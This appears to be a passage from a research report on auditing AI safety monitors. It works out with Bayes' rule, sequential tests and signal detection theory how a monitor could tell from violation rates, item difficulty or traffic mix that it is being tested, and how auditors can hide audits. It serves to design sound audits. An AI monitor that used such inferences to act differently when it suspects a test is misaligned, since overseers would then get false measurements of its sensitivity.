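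| Judge | Reworded policy, clear items | Reworded policy, ambiguous items | Lenient policy, clear items | Lenient policy, ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7% | 3.8% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5% | 25.9% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Gemini's rewording figures are high partly because they count unreadable replies as changes.

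When the policy became more lenient, all four judges changed their verdicts more often on ambiguous items than on clear ones, as expected for items near the boundary. But the test included only 50 ambiguous items per judge, and only Gemini's gap is clearly larger than sampling error. Rewording affected clear and ambiguous items about equally. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of changed verdicts were on clear items after a rewording that should have made no difference.

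Human disagreement therefore predicts only part of a judge's instability. The judges were also unstable on mostly different items. For any two judges, rewording changed both verdicts on fewer than 20% of the items where it changed at least one.

### How difficulty can give an audit away

Difficulty can distinguish an audit from production even when the violation rates match. Suppose 10% of a monitor's production items are ambiguous, but an auditor uses a set in which half are ambiguous, as in Weng and colleagues' sample. The monitor will encounter ambiguous items five times as often as usual. If it reads many items together or remembers earlier ones, it could notice that it is uncertain unusually often. Reducing the number of violations wouldn't remove this cue, because the benign items could still be ambiguous.

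Unusually clear-cut cases can be just as revealing. In Anthropic's real sessions, the monitor's two passes disagreed on about one harmless command in 12. A stream of only blatant violations and plainly harmless items would not resemble that traffic. Williams and colleagues observe that conventional safety tests are unrepresentative of real use and generally recognizable as tests, but they list these as separate problems and don't attribute the recognition to difficulty.

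Difficulty can reveal an audit only if the monitor notices it. A violation that the monitor confidently approves adds to its error count but gives it no reason to suspect a test. The histogram of the monitor's scores is therefore the most useful measure of this cue, even though it doesn't show confident mistakes. An auditor matching an audit set's difficulty to production should compare the monitor's own scores on both, because two sets with the same level of human disagreement may still differ greatly in how difficult they seem to the monitor.

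## What can a monitor infer from a single item?

A monitor that judges each item in a fresh context can't count violations across items or notice that hard cases have become unusually common. But if violations are much more common in audits than in production, finding one still makes it more likely that the item is part of an audit. The strength of this evidence depends on how many violations the auditor adds and how many occur naturally.

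### From rates to suspicion

Suppose a monitor handles a million calls, 0.1% of them are audit items, and half of the audit items are violations. In production, one item in 10,000 is a violation, close to the rates that Williams and colleagues measured for graphic violence and non-violent wrongdoing. Assume for now that the monitor detects every violation and has access to all these rates.

| | Violations | Benign items | Total |
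|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Production | 100 | 998,900 | 999,000 |

Of the 600 violations, 500 come from the audit, so when the monitor recognises a violation, there is an 83% chance that it is a test. Only 500 of the 999,400 benign items come from the audit, so the chance is 0.05% when the monitor recognises a benign item.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the same answer. It multiplies the prior odds (the odds before seeing the evidence) by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is under one explanation than under the other:

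P(test | violation) / P(production | violation) = [P(test) / P(production)] × [P(violation | test) / P(violation | production)]

Here the prior odds are 1/999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.0001, or 5,000. Their product is about 5, and odds of five to one are a probability of 83%. The number of audit items appears in both terms and cancels out, as does the number of production items. That leaves a simpler rule:

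odds that a recognised violation is a test = audit violations / natural violations

Natural violations are those that occur in production without the auditor's involvement. Both counts must cover the same stream over the same period.

The simpler form also makes a common mistake less likely. Someone who hears that violations are 5,000 times as common in audits may forget how rare audits are and conclude that a violation almost certainly comes from one. Lawyers face a similar problem when the evidence is a rare event and all its possible causes are rare too. Mackor and Prakken, in *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio's of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events*, use two case studies to suggest that people make fewer errors when the prior odds include the rarity of both causes, instead of leaving one for the likelihood ratio. The ratio of counts includes both because it compares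 the two sources of violations directly.

### Why benign filler doesn't help

Before reading an item, the monitor should put the chance of a test at 0.1%. Reading a benign item should halve that estimate, while reading a violation should raise it to more than 80%. The monitor therefore has the most reason to suspect a test when it reads the items that an auditor uses to measure sensitivity. If it behaves differently when it suspects a test, the audit could measure its false positive rate accurately but get its sensitivity badly wrong. Finding the same false positive rate in the audit as in production would then be little evidence that the sensitivity estimate is sound.

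Adding benign items to an audit doesn't make a recognised violation less likely to be a test. In the example, 499,000 more benign items would reduce the audit's violation rate from 50% to 0.1%, but the stream would still contain 500 audit violations and 100 natural ones, so a recognised violation would still be a test with probability 83%. In Bayes' rule, the added items make the likelihood ratio 500 times smaller and the prior odds 500 times larger, so the two changes cancel. Matching production's rate of one in 10,000 would take five million audit items, about five times the number of production items. A violation would then be no more likely to be a test than any other item, but only because 83% of all items would be tests.

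Making the violations look more realistic doesn't remove this cue either, as long as the monitor still recognises them. Tests of AI agents have a related problem. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models revised simulated conversations turn by turn to make them look more like real use, realism usually conflicted with keeping to the test's intended purpose. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes rewriting scenarios that test whether an agent will disable its own oversight. After three to five rewrites, the scenarios barely worked as tests, but the model judging their realism still classified them as tests. It judged them more realistic only when the rewriter no longer had to preserve the conflict they were meant to test, between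 the agent's goals and its overseers'.

Airport security offers a human parallel. Real weapons are rare in passengers' bags, so many airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of real baggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many threats they catch. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images, and the screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scenario. But even a flawless image can reveal the test, because a bomb on the screen is far more likely to be a projection than a real bomb.

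### How many violations an auditor can add

Auditors can weaken the cue by adding fewer violations or by spreading them over a stream with more natural ones. To keep suspicion of a recognised violation at or below a limit L, they need

audit violations ≤ natural violations × L / (1 − L)

A limit of 10% allows one audit violation for every nine natural ones. In the example, that means 11 audit violations per million calls instead of 500. A useful estimate of the miss rate needs about 100 audit violations, which would require 900 natural violations, or about nine million production calls. Handling that many calls could take a busy service days and a small one years.

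The limit has to hold for each kind of violation that the monitor can distinguish. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* makes the same point about medical tests. The chance that a randomly picked person has a disease is its prevalence in the population, but the disease is far more common among patients with a distinctive rash and a high fever.

At the production rates that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4, a million replies contain about 37 self-harm violations and 1,102 sexual-content violations. If an auditor added 250 of each, the probability that a recognised violation was a test would be 87% for self-harm and 18% for sexual content. The combined figure, about 30%, would greatly understate the probability for self-harm. To collect 100 audit violations of one kind while keeping this probability within the 10% limit, the auditor would need about 820,000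 production replies for sexual content and 24 million for self-harm.

### When the monitor can't be sure

Real monitors make mistakes, so a monitor that is inclined to flag an item doesn't know that the item is a violation. It should compare the flags it would raise in the audit with those it would raise in production. If s is its sensitivity and f its false positive rate, then

odds that a flagged item is a test = (s × audit violations + f × audit benign items) / (s × natural violations + f × production benign items)

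With the error rates that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's monitor (83% sensitivity on real overeager actions, 0.4% false positives on ordinary commands), the monitor in the example would flag 417 audit items, 83 natural violations and nearly 4,000 benign production items. A flagged item is then a test with probability about 9%, not 83%, because most production flags are false alarms. (That the sensitivity also equals the earlier 83% is a coincidence.)

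A more accurate monitor gets a stronger cue. The next table keeps sensitivity at 83% and varies only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms in production, per million calls | Probability that a flagged item is a test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 3,996 | 9% |
| 0.04% | 400 | 46% |
| 0.004% | 40 | 77% |
| 0 | 0 | 83% |

Raising sensitivity matters much less. If the monitor caught every violation but kept its false positive rate of 0.4%, the probability would rise only from 9% to 11%.

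In Claude Code's monitor, the cue can change within a single call. The quick first pass flags 8.5% of benign commands and 93.4% of real overeager actions, so in the example, an item flagged at that stage has only a 0.6% chance of being a test. The reasoning pass clears most of the false alarms, and the chance rises to 9% for items it would still flag.

That 9% is an average over very different kinds of flags. Suppose the monitor confidently flags 60% of violations but only 0.001% of benign items, its other flags are hesitant, and its overall error rates are unchanged. An item it flags confidently then has an 81% chance of being a test, while one it flags hesitantly has a 3% chance. So even a monitor whose flags are mostly false alarms may have good reason to suspect a test when it sees a command that posts passwords to an outside website, because benign commands hardly ever look like that.

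### Adding difficulty to the calculation

An item's difficulty adds further evidence if audits and production have different shares of borderline cases. For a recognised violation, the odds become

odds of a test = (audit violations / natural violations) × [P(d | violation, test) / P(d | violation, production)]

where d is "borderline" or "blatant". The new likelihood ratio compares how common that level of difficulty is among the violations in each stream. The next table assumes that 20 of the 100 natural violations are borderline and 80 are blatant. One auditor uses 250 of each kind, while another writes mostly blatant violations.

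| Audit | Kind of violation | Audit violations | Natural violations | Likelihood ratio for difficulty | Probability of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half borderline | Borderline | 250 | 20 | 2.5 | 93% |
| Half borderline | Blatant | 250 | 80 | 0.63 | 76% |
| Mostly blatant | Borderline | 25 | 20 | 0.25 | 56% |
| Mostly blatant | Blatant | 475 | 80 | 1.19 | 86% |

A borderline violation should raise a monitor's suspicion only if borderline violations make up a larger share of the auditor's violations than of natural ones. The same is true of blatant violations. The airport screeners gave an example of a blatant one, a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

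In practice, a monitor often can't tell whether a borderline item is a violation, and then the cue is much weaker. If half of all audit items and 2% of production items are borderline, the stream contains 500 borderline audit items and about 20,000 borderline production items. If a monitor knows only that an item is borderline, it should estimate about a 2% chance that the item is a test. A single blatant violation is therefore usually stronger evidence of an audit than a single borderline item, even when borderline items are far more common in the audit than in production.

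Multiplying the two cues is safe if the difficulty ratio is calculated from violations alone, as in the formula above. A ratio calculated from all items can mislead. In this example, borderline items are 25 times as common in the audit as in production (50% against 2%). Multiplying the earlier odds of five by 25 would give a probability of 99%, but the correct figure for a borderline violation is 93%. The higher figure counts some of the evidence twice, because natural violations are already ten times as likely to be borderline as production items overall.

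The all-items ratio would be correct if difficulty and violation status were independent within the audit and within production. *Honey authenticity*, which applies forensic reasoning to tests for adulterated honey, gives the same condition for combining laboratory findings. Three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, have a combined ratio of 125, but if two findings are strongly correlated, a cautious analyst counts only one of them. For medical tests performed in sequence, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls independence of the results given the patient's true condition a "strong assumption". Independence is also a strong assumption for audits, because auditors often choose violations and hard cases together.

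The same arithmetic applies to cues such as an item's format. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to separate tests from real traffic, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests and 5.38% of production conversations as tests, mostly because of obvious features such as exam-style questions. A "test" label therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 18. If one call in a thousand is an audit, the label raises the probability of a test to only 1.8%. A recognised violation is much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 5,000.

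### What the monitor would have to know

These probabilities assume the monitor knows the rates. A monitor without memory can't learn them from its own traffic, so it could know them only from its instructions or training. Airport screeners, by contrast, get frequent feedback on projected images and can learn from experience how rarely a threat is real.

Errors in the monitor's estimates of the rates change the result substantially. If it underestimated the audit rate tenfold, or overestimated the natural violation rate tenfold, it would put the chance that a recognised violation is a test at 33% instead of 83%. If it overestimated the audit rate tenfold, it would put that chance at 98%.

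An operator could state the rates in the monitor's instructions but has little need to. As Anthropic describes it, the prompt for Claude Code's monitor covers how to interpret commands, what the user has authorised, what to block and what to allow as an exception, but not how often violations occur.

Training gives a monitor only a rough idea of how often violations occur naturally. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that the probabilities a language model absorbs from text match real frequencies only if the text reports events faithfully and in proportion, which is uncommon. People write about an agent that deleted a company's database, not about the thousands of commands that worked as intended. A model trained on such text could overestimate the natural violation rate and so suspect a test too rarely. Training on published benchmarks tends to make the model more suspicious, because it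 learns that violations often appear in tests.

Specialised training could weaken the cue much more. The training data for DT-Guard is 39% unsafe. A monitor that used this figure as the violation rate in production would not treat a violation as unusual, and would estimate a 0.13% chance that a violating item was a test. Newer models may have been trained on the production rates that OpenAI published, but those rates describe consumer chat and may not apply to other products. The share of calls that are audits is even harder to learn, because each operator sets it and can change it at any time.

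Even without exact figures, a monitor can become suspicious if it has learned that a certain kind of violation is more common in tests than in real use. The LessWrong post describes short scenarios with conflicting goals and outside pressure as "extremely common in evaluations and equally rare in real life". One commenter adds that treating any high-stakes situation as a test would be a fairly accurate rule at present. A model could learn such a rule from its training data without estimating how common these situations are in tests or in real use.

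### Whether the monitor would use what it knows

A monitor that knows the rates must also combine them correctly. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this ability by giving language models the prior probabilities of eight invented protein classes, the results of up to six experiments, and the exact distributions of each class's hidden attributes and of the results those attributes produce. The models had to work out from these how likely each result was for each class before applying Bayes' rule. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models departed substantially from Bayes' rule. With reasoning switched on, the three that supported it came close to the correct answers. A monitor like Claude Code's reasons only about commands that its first pass has flagged. Those are the items most likely to arouse suspicion, so it would have its best chance of inferring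 that it is being audited where that inference affects the sensitivity estimate.

But Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior probabilities and the distributions in the prompt, whereas a monitor would have to recall its rates from training. In a separate test, they asked models for probabilities of related future events. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, the answers broke basic rules of probability more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B's in one case out of 30. A monitor that starts a new conversation for each item might therefore use different implicit rates each time, and suspect a test when it sees one violation but not when it sees a similar one.

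*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) comes closer to testing rates learned in training. The researchers told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, then did so again after learning that one of them had recently performed surgery. Their revised estimates were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their own figures. But in at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. If no nurses perform surgery, the person who did must be the doctor whatever the base rate, so the result is weak evidence that models use base rates well. The order of the questions also affected the answers. Claude always put the chance that this person was the doctor at 100% if it had first estimated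 how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, and at a median of 95% if it hadn't.

A monitor might also never consider whether an item is a test. Researchers can ask it, but another commenter on the LessWrong post points out that asking changes the prior odds. Users rarely ask a model whether it is being tested, so a model that is asked may reasonably start from even odds instead of one in a thousand. In the worked example, even odds would raise the probability of a test to 99.98% for a recognised violation and from 0.05% to 33% for a benign item. Researchers who ask directly can therefore find strong suspicion in a monitor that would have had almost none in ordinary use.

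## How many items does a monitor need to see before the mix gives the audit away?

A monitor that reads many items together, or remembers earlier ones, can combine evidence that would be weak in any single item. If violations make up 0.1% of production traffic and half of an audit, the monitor needs about two items to recognise the audit. If they make up only 0.2% of the audit, it needs more than 11,000. These figures assume that the monitor recognises every violation and knows both rates, so real monitors would usually need more items.

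### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a stream is either production traffic with violation rate p or an audit with a higher rate q. Each item multiplies the odds of an audit by its likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the monitor can keep a running total of log-likelihood ratios:

violation: add ln(q / p)

benign item: add ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

A positive total is evidence of an audit, and a negative one is evidence of production. With p = 0.1% and q = 1%, a violation adds 2.30 and a benign item subtracts 0.009, so about 250 benign items cancel out one violation.

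The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average evidence per item when the stream really is an audit:

D = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

For an audit rate of 1%, D is 0.0141.

The monitor also needs a rule for when to stop. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced one that keeps reading until the total reaches an upper or a lower limit. For a 1% chance of error either way, the limits are ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 and −4.6. At the upper limit the monitor concludes that it is in an audit, and at the lower limit that it is in production. In an audit, 99% of runs end at the upper limit and 1% at the lower, so the average final total is about 4.5, and

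average number of items ≈ 4.5 / D

The table applies this to three audit rates, with a production rate of 0.1%. The last column uses the corresponding formula for a real production stream.

| Audit rate | Evidence from a violation | Evidence from a benign item | D | Items to recognise an audit | Items to recognise production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +6.21 | −0.69 | 2.76 | about 2 | about 7 |
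| 1% | +2.30 | −0.0090 | 0.0141 | about 320 | about 670 |
| 0.2% | +0.69 | −0.0010 | 0.00039 | about 11,600 | about 14,700 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of items needed because the last violation usually carries the total past the limit. For the 50% audit, it gives 1.6 items, while the true average is about 2.2. For the 1% audit, the true average is about 390.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Sequential analysis* credits Wald with establishing that stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough considerably reduces the average number of observations. In the 0.2% case, a test that fixed the number of items in advance would need roughly 31,000 items for the same error rates.

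The limits of ±4.6 don't account for how rare audits are. If only one stream in 1,000 is an audit, a monitor needs a total of 11.5 to be 99% sure that it is in one, which takes about two and a half times as many items. It also needs a reasonable estimate of the audit's violation rate. A monitor that assumes half of an audit's items are violations would conclude that it was in production after seven benign items in a row, but 93% of audits with a 1% violation rate begin that way.

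### How many violations can hide in production traffic

An auditor can scatter test items through production traffic instead of running a separate audit. To detect them, a monitor with memory has to notice a small excess of violations. A million items with a natural violation rate of 1 in 10,000 contain 100 violations on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, so a total with 10 added violations could easily occur by chance. Even a monitor that knew the exact natural rate and used the best possible test would be wrong about 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the auditor added 100 violations, the monitor would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

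For m added violations among n production items, the total evidence is approximately

m² / (2np)

as long as m is small compared with np, the number of natural violations. Keeping the evidence constant as traffic grows means increasing m in proportion to √n. A hundred times as much traffic can therefore hide only ten times as many added violations.

Researchers in steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking objects such as images, call this the square-root law. The version in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) closely fits the audit problem. The object is a string of n independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability p, and hiding the message changes that probability to q for m of the bits. For an audit, each 1 represents a violation. A detector can become as accurate as desired if m grows faster than √n, but every detector eventually does little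 better than guessing if m grows more slowly. Experiments with four detection methods in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) agreed closely with the law.

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a similar result for radio signals hidden in background noise. They measured secrecy by adding the observer's false alarm probability, α, to the probability of missing a real transmission, β. Guessing gives a sum of 1. For the best possible test,

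α + β = 1 − V

where V is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two explanations give to each outcome. In the example with 10 added violations, V is about 0.37 and the errors sum to 0.63. The proof uses two properties of Kullback–Leibler divergence: it adds up over independent observations, and for a small change it grows with the square of the change. Together these produce the square root.

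The law applies only when the hidden items differ statistically from their surroundings. Ker notes that a perfect system, whose output has the same distribution as ordinary objects, can hide an amount proportional to n. Similarly, an auditor could add any number of items with production's mix without changing the violation rate. But violations would be as rare among those items as in production, so they would measure sensitivity no more efficiently than production items do.

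An audit is much harder to hide from a monitor with memory of past items. An auditor can add 100 violations to nine million production items without exceeding the 10% limit on single-item suspicion. But the excess would be more than three standard deviations, which a monitor with memory of the whole stream could detect with an error rate of about 5%. Keeping the excess to one standard deviation would take 100 million production items. A monitor that detected the excess could infer that an audit was probably under way, but it couldn't tell which violations were tests, because each one it recognised would still have only a 10% chance of belonging to the audit.

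### Comparing whole distributions

An audit that matches production's violation rate can still be identified by the difficulty of its items. If 10% of production items and 50% of audit items are borderline, D is 0.51 for difficulty alone, and a monitor that recognises borderline items would need to see only about ten items to identify the audit. A monitor's scores carry more information than a split into borderline and clear items, because the whole distribution of scores can differ between an audit and production.

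An auditor can look for such differences with a classifier two-sample test, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe in five steps. Applied to an audit, the procedure is:

1. Take equal numbers of production and audit items and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the source from each item's score or other features.
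4. Measure its accuracy on the items set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected if the two sources have the same distribution.

With 1,000 items set aside for testing, a classifier that guesses at random will score above 52.6% only 5% of the time. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for statistical power implies that if the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, the test will detect the difference 94% of the time. With 100 items, the detection rate drops to 26%. A small test that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that the sets match.

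Auditors can also report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the classifier gives a random audit item a higher "audit" score than a random production item, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

AUC measures how well the classifier separates individual items, so an AUC close to 0.5 doesn't guarantee that an audit is hidden. If an audit has a 1% violation rate, production has a 0.1% rate, and the items differ only in violation status, the AUC is 0.5045 because most items in both are benign. A monitor with memory can still identify that audit after a few hundred items.

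An AUC calculated directly from the monitor's scores can also miss a difference in the shape of the two score distributions. Production scores might cluster at the two extremes while audit scores cluster in the middle, with the same average for both. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared normally distributed data with data that had the same mean and variance but a different shape. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks as AUC does, performed worst of the tests they tried. A small neural network trained to tell the samples apart did much better, because it could learn that both very high and very low values pointed to the same source.

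The classifier's output can also provide the likelihood ratio used in Wald's test. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) shows that this ratio equals the classifier's odds multiplied by a known constant, which is 1 when the two samples are the same size. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the average logarithm of the ratio on new audit items estimates D, and 4.5 divided by that average is roughly the number of items a monitor would need. This estimate may be too high if the monitor notices features that the classifier missed.

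### An experiment with a gradual change in traffic

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tests how quickly a detector attached to Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, can pick up a changing mix. Llama Guard 3 labels pairs of prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. The detector reads the classifier's internal activations, estimates the probability that each verdict is correct, and counts low estimates separately for safe and unsafe verdicts.

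A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test suits a stream that may change at an unknown time. It adds up log-likelihood ratios much as Wald's test does, but measures the total from its lowest point so far. Otherwise, a long period of normal traffic would build up a large negative total that later evidence of a change would first have to cancel.

Each run began with 2,000 items of unchanged traffic. Over the next 19,000 items, the researchers raised the injection rate, the probability of drawing an item from one new category of harm such as fraud or violence, from zero to 30%. They tested ten categories ten times each. The detector raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median injection rate of 11.5%. By then, about 420 of the 7,300 items since the injection began would have come from the new category. Those 420 items were a mix of safe and unsafe, so the injection rate isn't the same as the rise in the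 violation rate.

In two further tests, the researchers injected items that the classifier wrongly blocked. The detector raised an alarm in all 20 runs, at a median rate of 5.7%.

It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without injected items, or 15.6%, which is below the 30% allowance the researchers had set. The 90 runs reused one stream with different random draws, so they are weaker evidence about false alarms than 90 independent samples of traffic would be.

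A simpler detector did almost as well. It compared the classifier's scores on recent and earlier traffic using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It caught all 100 changes, at a median rate of 13.4%, with no false alarms in the 90 unchanged runs. A detector can therefore find a shift in the mix from a monitor's ordinary scores, without access to its activations.

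Both detectors were separate programs with a record of normal traffic to compare against. Llama Guard judged each pair on its own, so it could not have noticed the change. The unchanged traffic came from a safety dataset and also contained harmful items. In production, where violations are far rarer, the same number of injected violations would probably stand out more.

### What makes the inference harder in practice

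A monitor that makes mistakes can count only its flags, which include false alarms. With the error rates Anthropic measured for Claude Code's monitor (83% sensitivity and 0.4% false positives), a monitor would flag 0.48% of items in production with a 0.1% violation rate and 0.57% in an audit with a 0.2% violation rate. These errors raise the number of items needed to recognise that audit from 11,600 to about 67,000. For a 1% audit the number rises from 320 to about 1,100, but for a 50% audit only from about two to five. The errors therefore help hide mild enrichment much more than heavy enrichment. A monitor that gave more weight to its confident flags would need fewer items.

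Changes in the production rate are a different problem, because reading more items doesn't average them out. Suppose the natural rate varies by 20% from week to week. With 10,000 natural violations, the count would vary by 2,000, compared with about 100 from random sampling. An auditor could add 1,000 violations in one week and stay well within the normal range. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) describes the radio equivalent, in which the observer has no constant level of background noise for comparison. A sender can then hide an amount proportional to n instead of √n. The observer is also at a disadvantage if it doesn't know when a transmission might occur, since it has to watch for much longer.

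In Sandoval and Topcu's experiment, a small drift in traffic was enough to make a third detector raise false alarms. The detector tracked the share of items on which the classifier had low confidence. This share was 6.1% in the traffic used to set the detector's threshold and 7.3% in later traffic without injected items, and the detector raised a false alarm in all 90 unchanged runs.

A detector can also become less sensitive to new harmful items when its reference for normal traffic already contains many. In another test, the researchers introduced several new categories one at a time and updated the detector's reference traffic after each. In two of five sequences, the detector eventually missed a new category. By then, injected categories made up 54% of the reference traffic in one case and 43% in the other. A monitor with many enriched audits in its memory might likewise fail to recognize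 the next one as unusual.

Short contexts limit how much evidence a monitor can collect. Suppose it reads 50 items at a time and forgets them afterwards. In an audit with a 1% violation rate, 61% of batches contain no violations. A batch with one violation makes an audit only about six times as likely as before. An audit that is half violations would put about 25 in each batch, which would be unmistakable. A monitor that judges each item in a fresh context has only the single-item cue.

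Even with a long context, a language model may not weigh all the items equally. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed small open models sequences of coin flips and measured the probability that the models gave to heads on the next flip. In one test, the coin landed on heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. The models' estimates broadly followed Bayes' rule, but the best fit gave less weight to older flips:

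heads count ← γ × heads count + 1 if the flip is heads, or + 0 if it is tails

The count for tails works the same way. If γ is 1, the model weights every flip equally. If γ is below 1, its effective memory is about 1 / (1 − γ) flips, or about 100 flips when γ is 0.99. With that memory, a monitor would retain about one violation at a time from an audit with a 1% violation rate, which is too few to identify the audit reliably.

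The models didn't fully learn a coin's bias even from 100 example flips. Telling them the bias worked less well than showing them flips, and models without instruction training largely ignored the stated bias. An operator who states the normal violation rate in a prompt therefore can't assume that such a model will use it correctly.

Newer models are better at this kind of inference. Filbry and colleagues found that models with reasoning switched on stayed consistent over ten or more observations, and that access to code let them approximate answers that have no exact formula. Ten observations are enough to detect an audit that is half violations, but an audit with 1% violations takes hundreds. A monitor that could run code and save its results wouldn't need to do the arithmetic in context, because a short program could count its flags and apply Wald's test.

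## Can the mix change a monitor's verdicts even if it suspects nothing?

In principle it can, because a monitor's threshold can shift with the violation rate it expects. Changing the mix shifts people's verdicts substantially, though not always in the same direction. AI judges' verdicts also depend on what else is in their context, but most experiments have varied the order of items or the record of past cases, not the violation rate.

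### The threshold rule

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separately measures how well a judge can distinguish two kinds of item and how much evidence the judge requires before choosing one. Suppose a monitor gives each item a suspicion score. Scores for benign items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for violations follow the same distribution shifted upwards by an amount called d′ ("d prime"). The larger d′ is, the less the two distributions overlap.

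To keep the expected cost of its mistakes as low as possible, the monitor should flag an item with score x when

P(x | violation) / P(x | benign) > [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the violation rate. If K stands for the whole right-hand side, this is the same as flagging every item whose score exceeds

d′/2 + ln(K) / d′

The table applies the rule to a monitor with d′ = 3 and equal costs for both mistakes.

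| Violation rate | Score needed for a flag | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 2.23 | 78% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.03 | 49% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 3.80 | 21% | 0.007% |

The monitor separates violations from benign items equally well in every row. Only its threshold changes, and at low violation rates the change is worthwhile. In 100,000 items with a violation rate of 0.1%, the strict threshold produces about 79 misses and 7 false alarms. The threshold that suits a balanced set would reduce the misses to 7 but produce about 6,700 false alarms.

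Treating misses as worse than false alarms can offset much of this shift. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at a 0.1% violation rate is 2.27, which gives 77% sensitivity and a 1.2% false positive rate.

Researchers can also work backwards from a judge's verdicts. If H is the share of violations it flags and F the share of benign items it flags, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

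c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal distribution. The criterion, c, measures reluctance to flag. It is zero for a judge with no bias either way, and it rises from 0 to 2.3 down the table.

The rule creates a gap between audit and production only if the monitor's estimate of p differs between them. A monitor that judges each item in a fresh context may have learned a threshold suited to p = 50% from balanced training data, but it would apply the same threshold in both settings.

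### People miss rare targets

Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching for targets missed 7% of them when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists replications with baggage X-rays, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards. In another replication, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 people found 58% of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 40% when only 10% did.

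Most of this effect comes from a stricter criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while d′ didn't change reliably. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

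*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) disputes the threshold explanation, proposing that people disengage from the task when targets are rare. If so, the human results would be weak evidence about AI monitors. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because its task was easy.

The rate of each type of target can matter as well as the overall rate. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time. A monitor that behaved similarly would miss its rarest violations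 most often. An audit with equal numbers of every type would hide this weakness, even if its overall violation rate matched production's.

The closest human parallel to an audit of a monitor is a study of breast cancer screening, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing an inserted case. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session.

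| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

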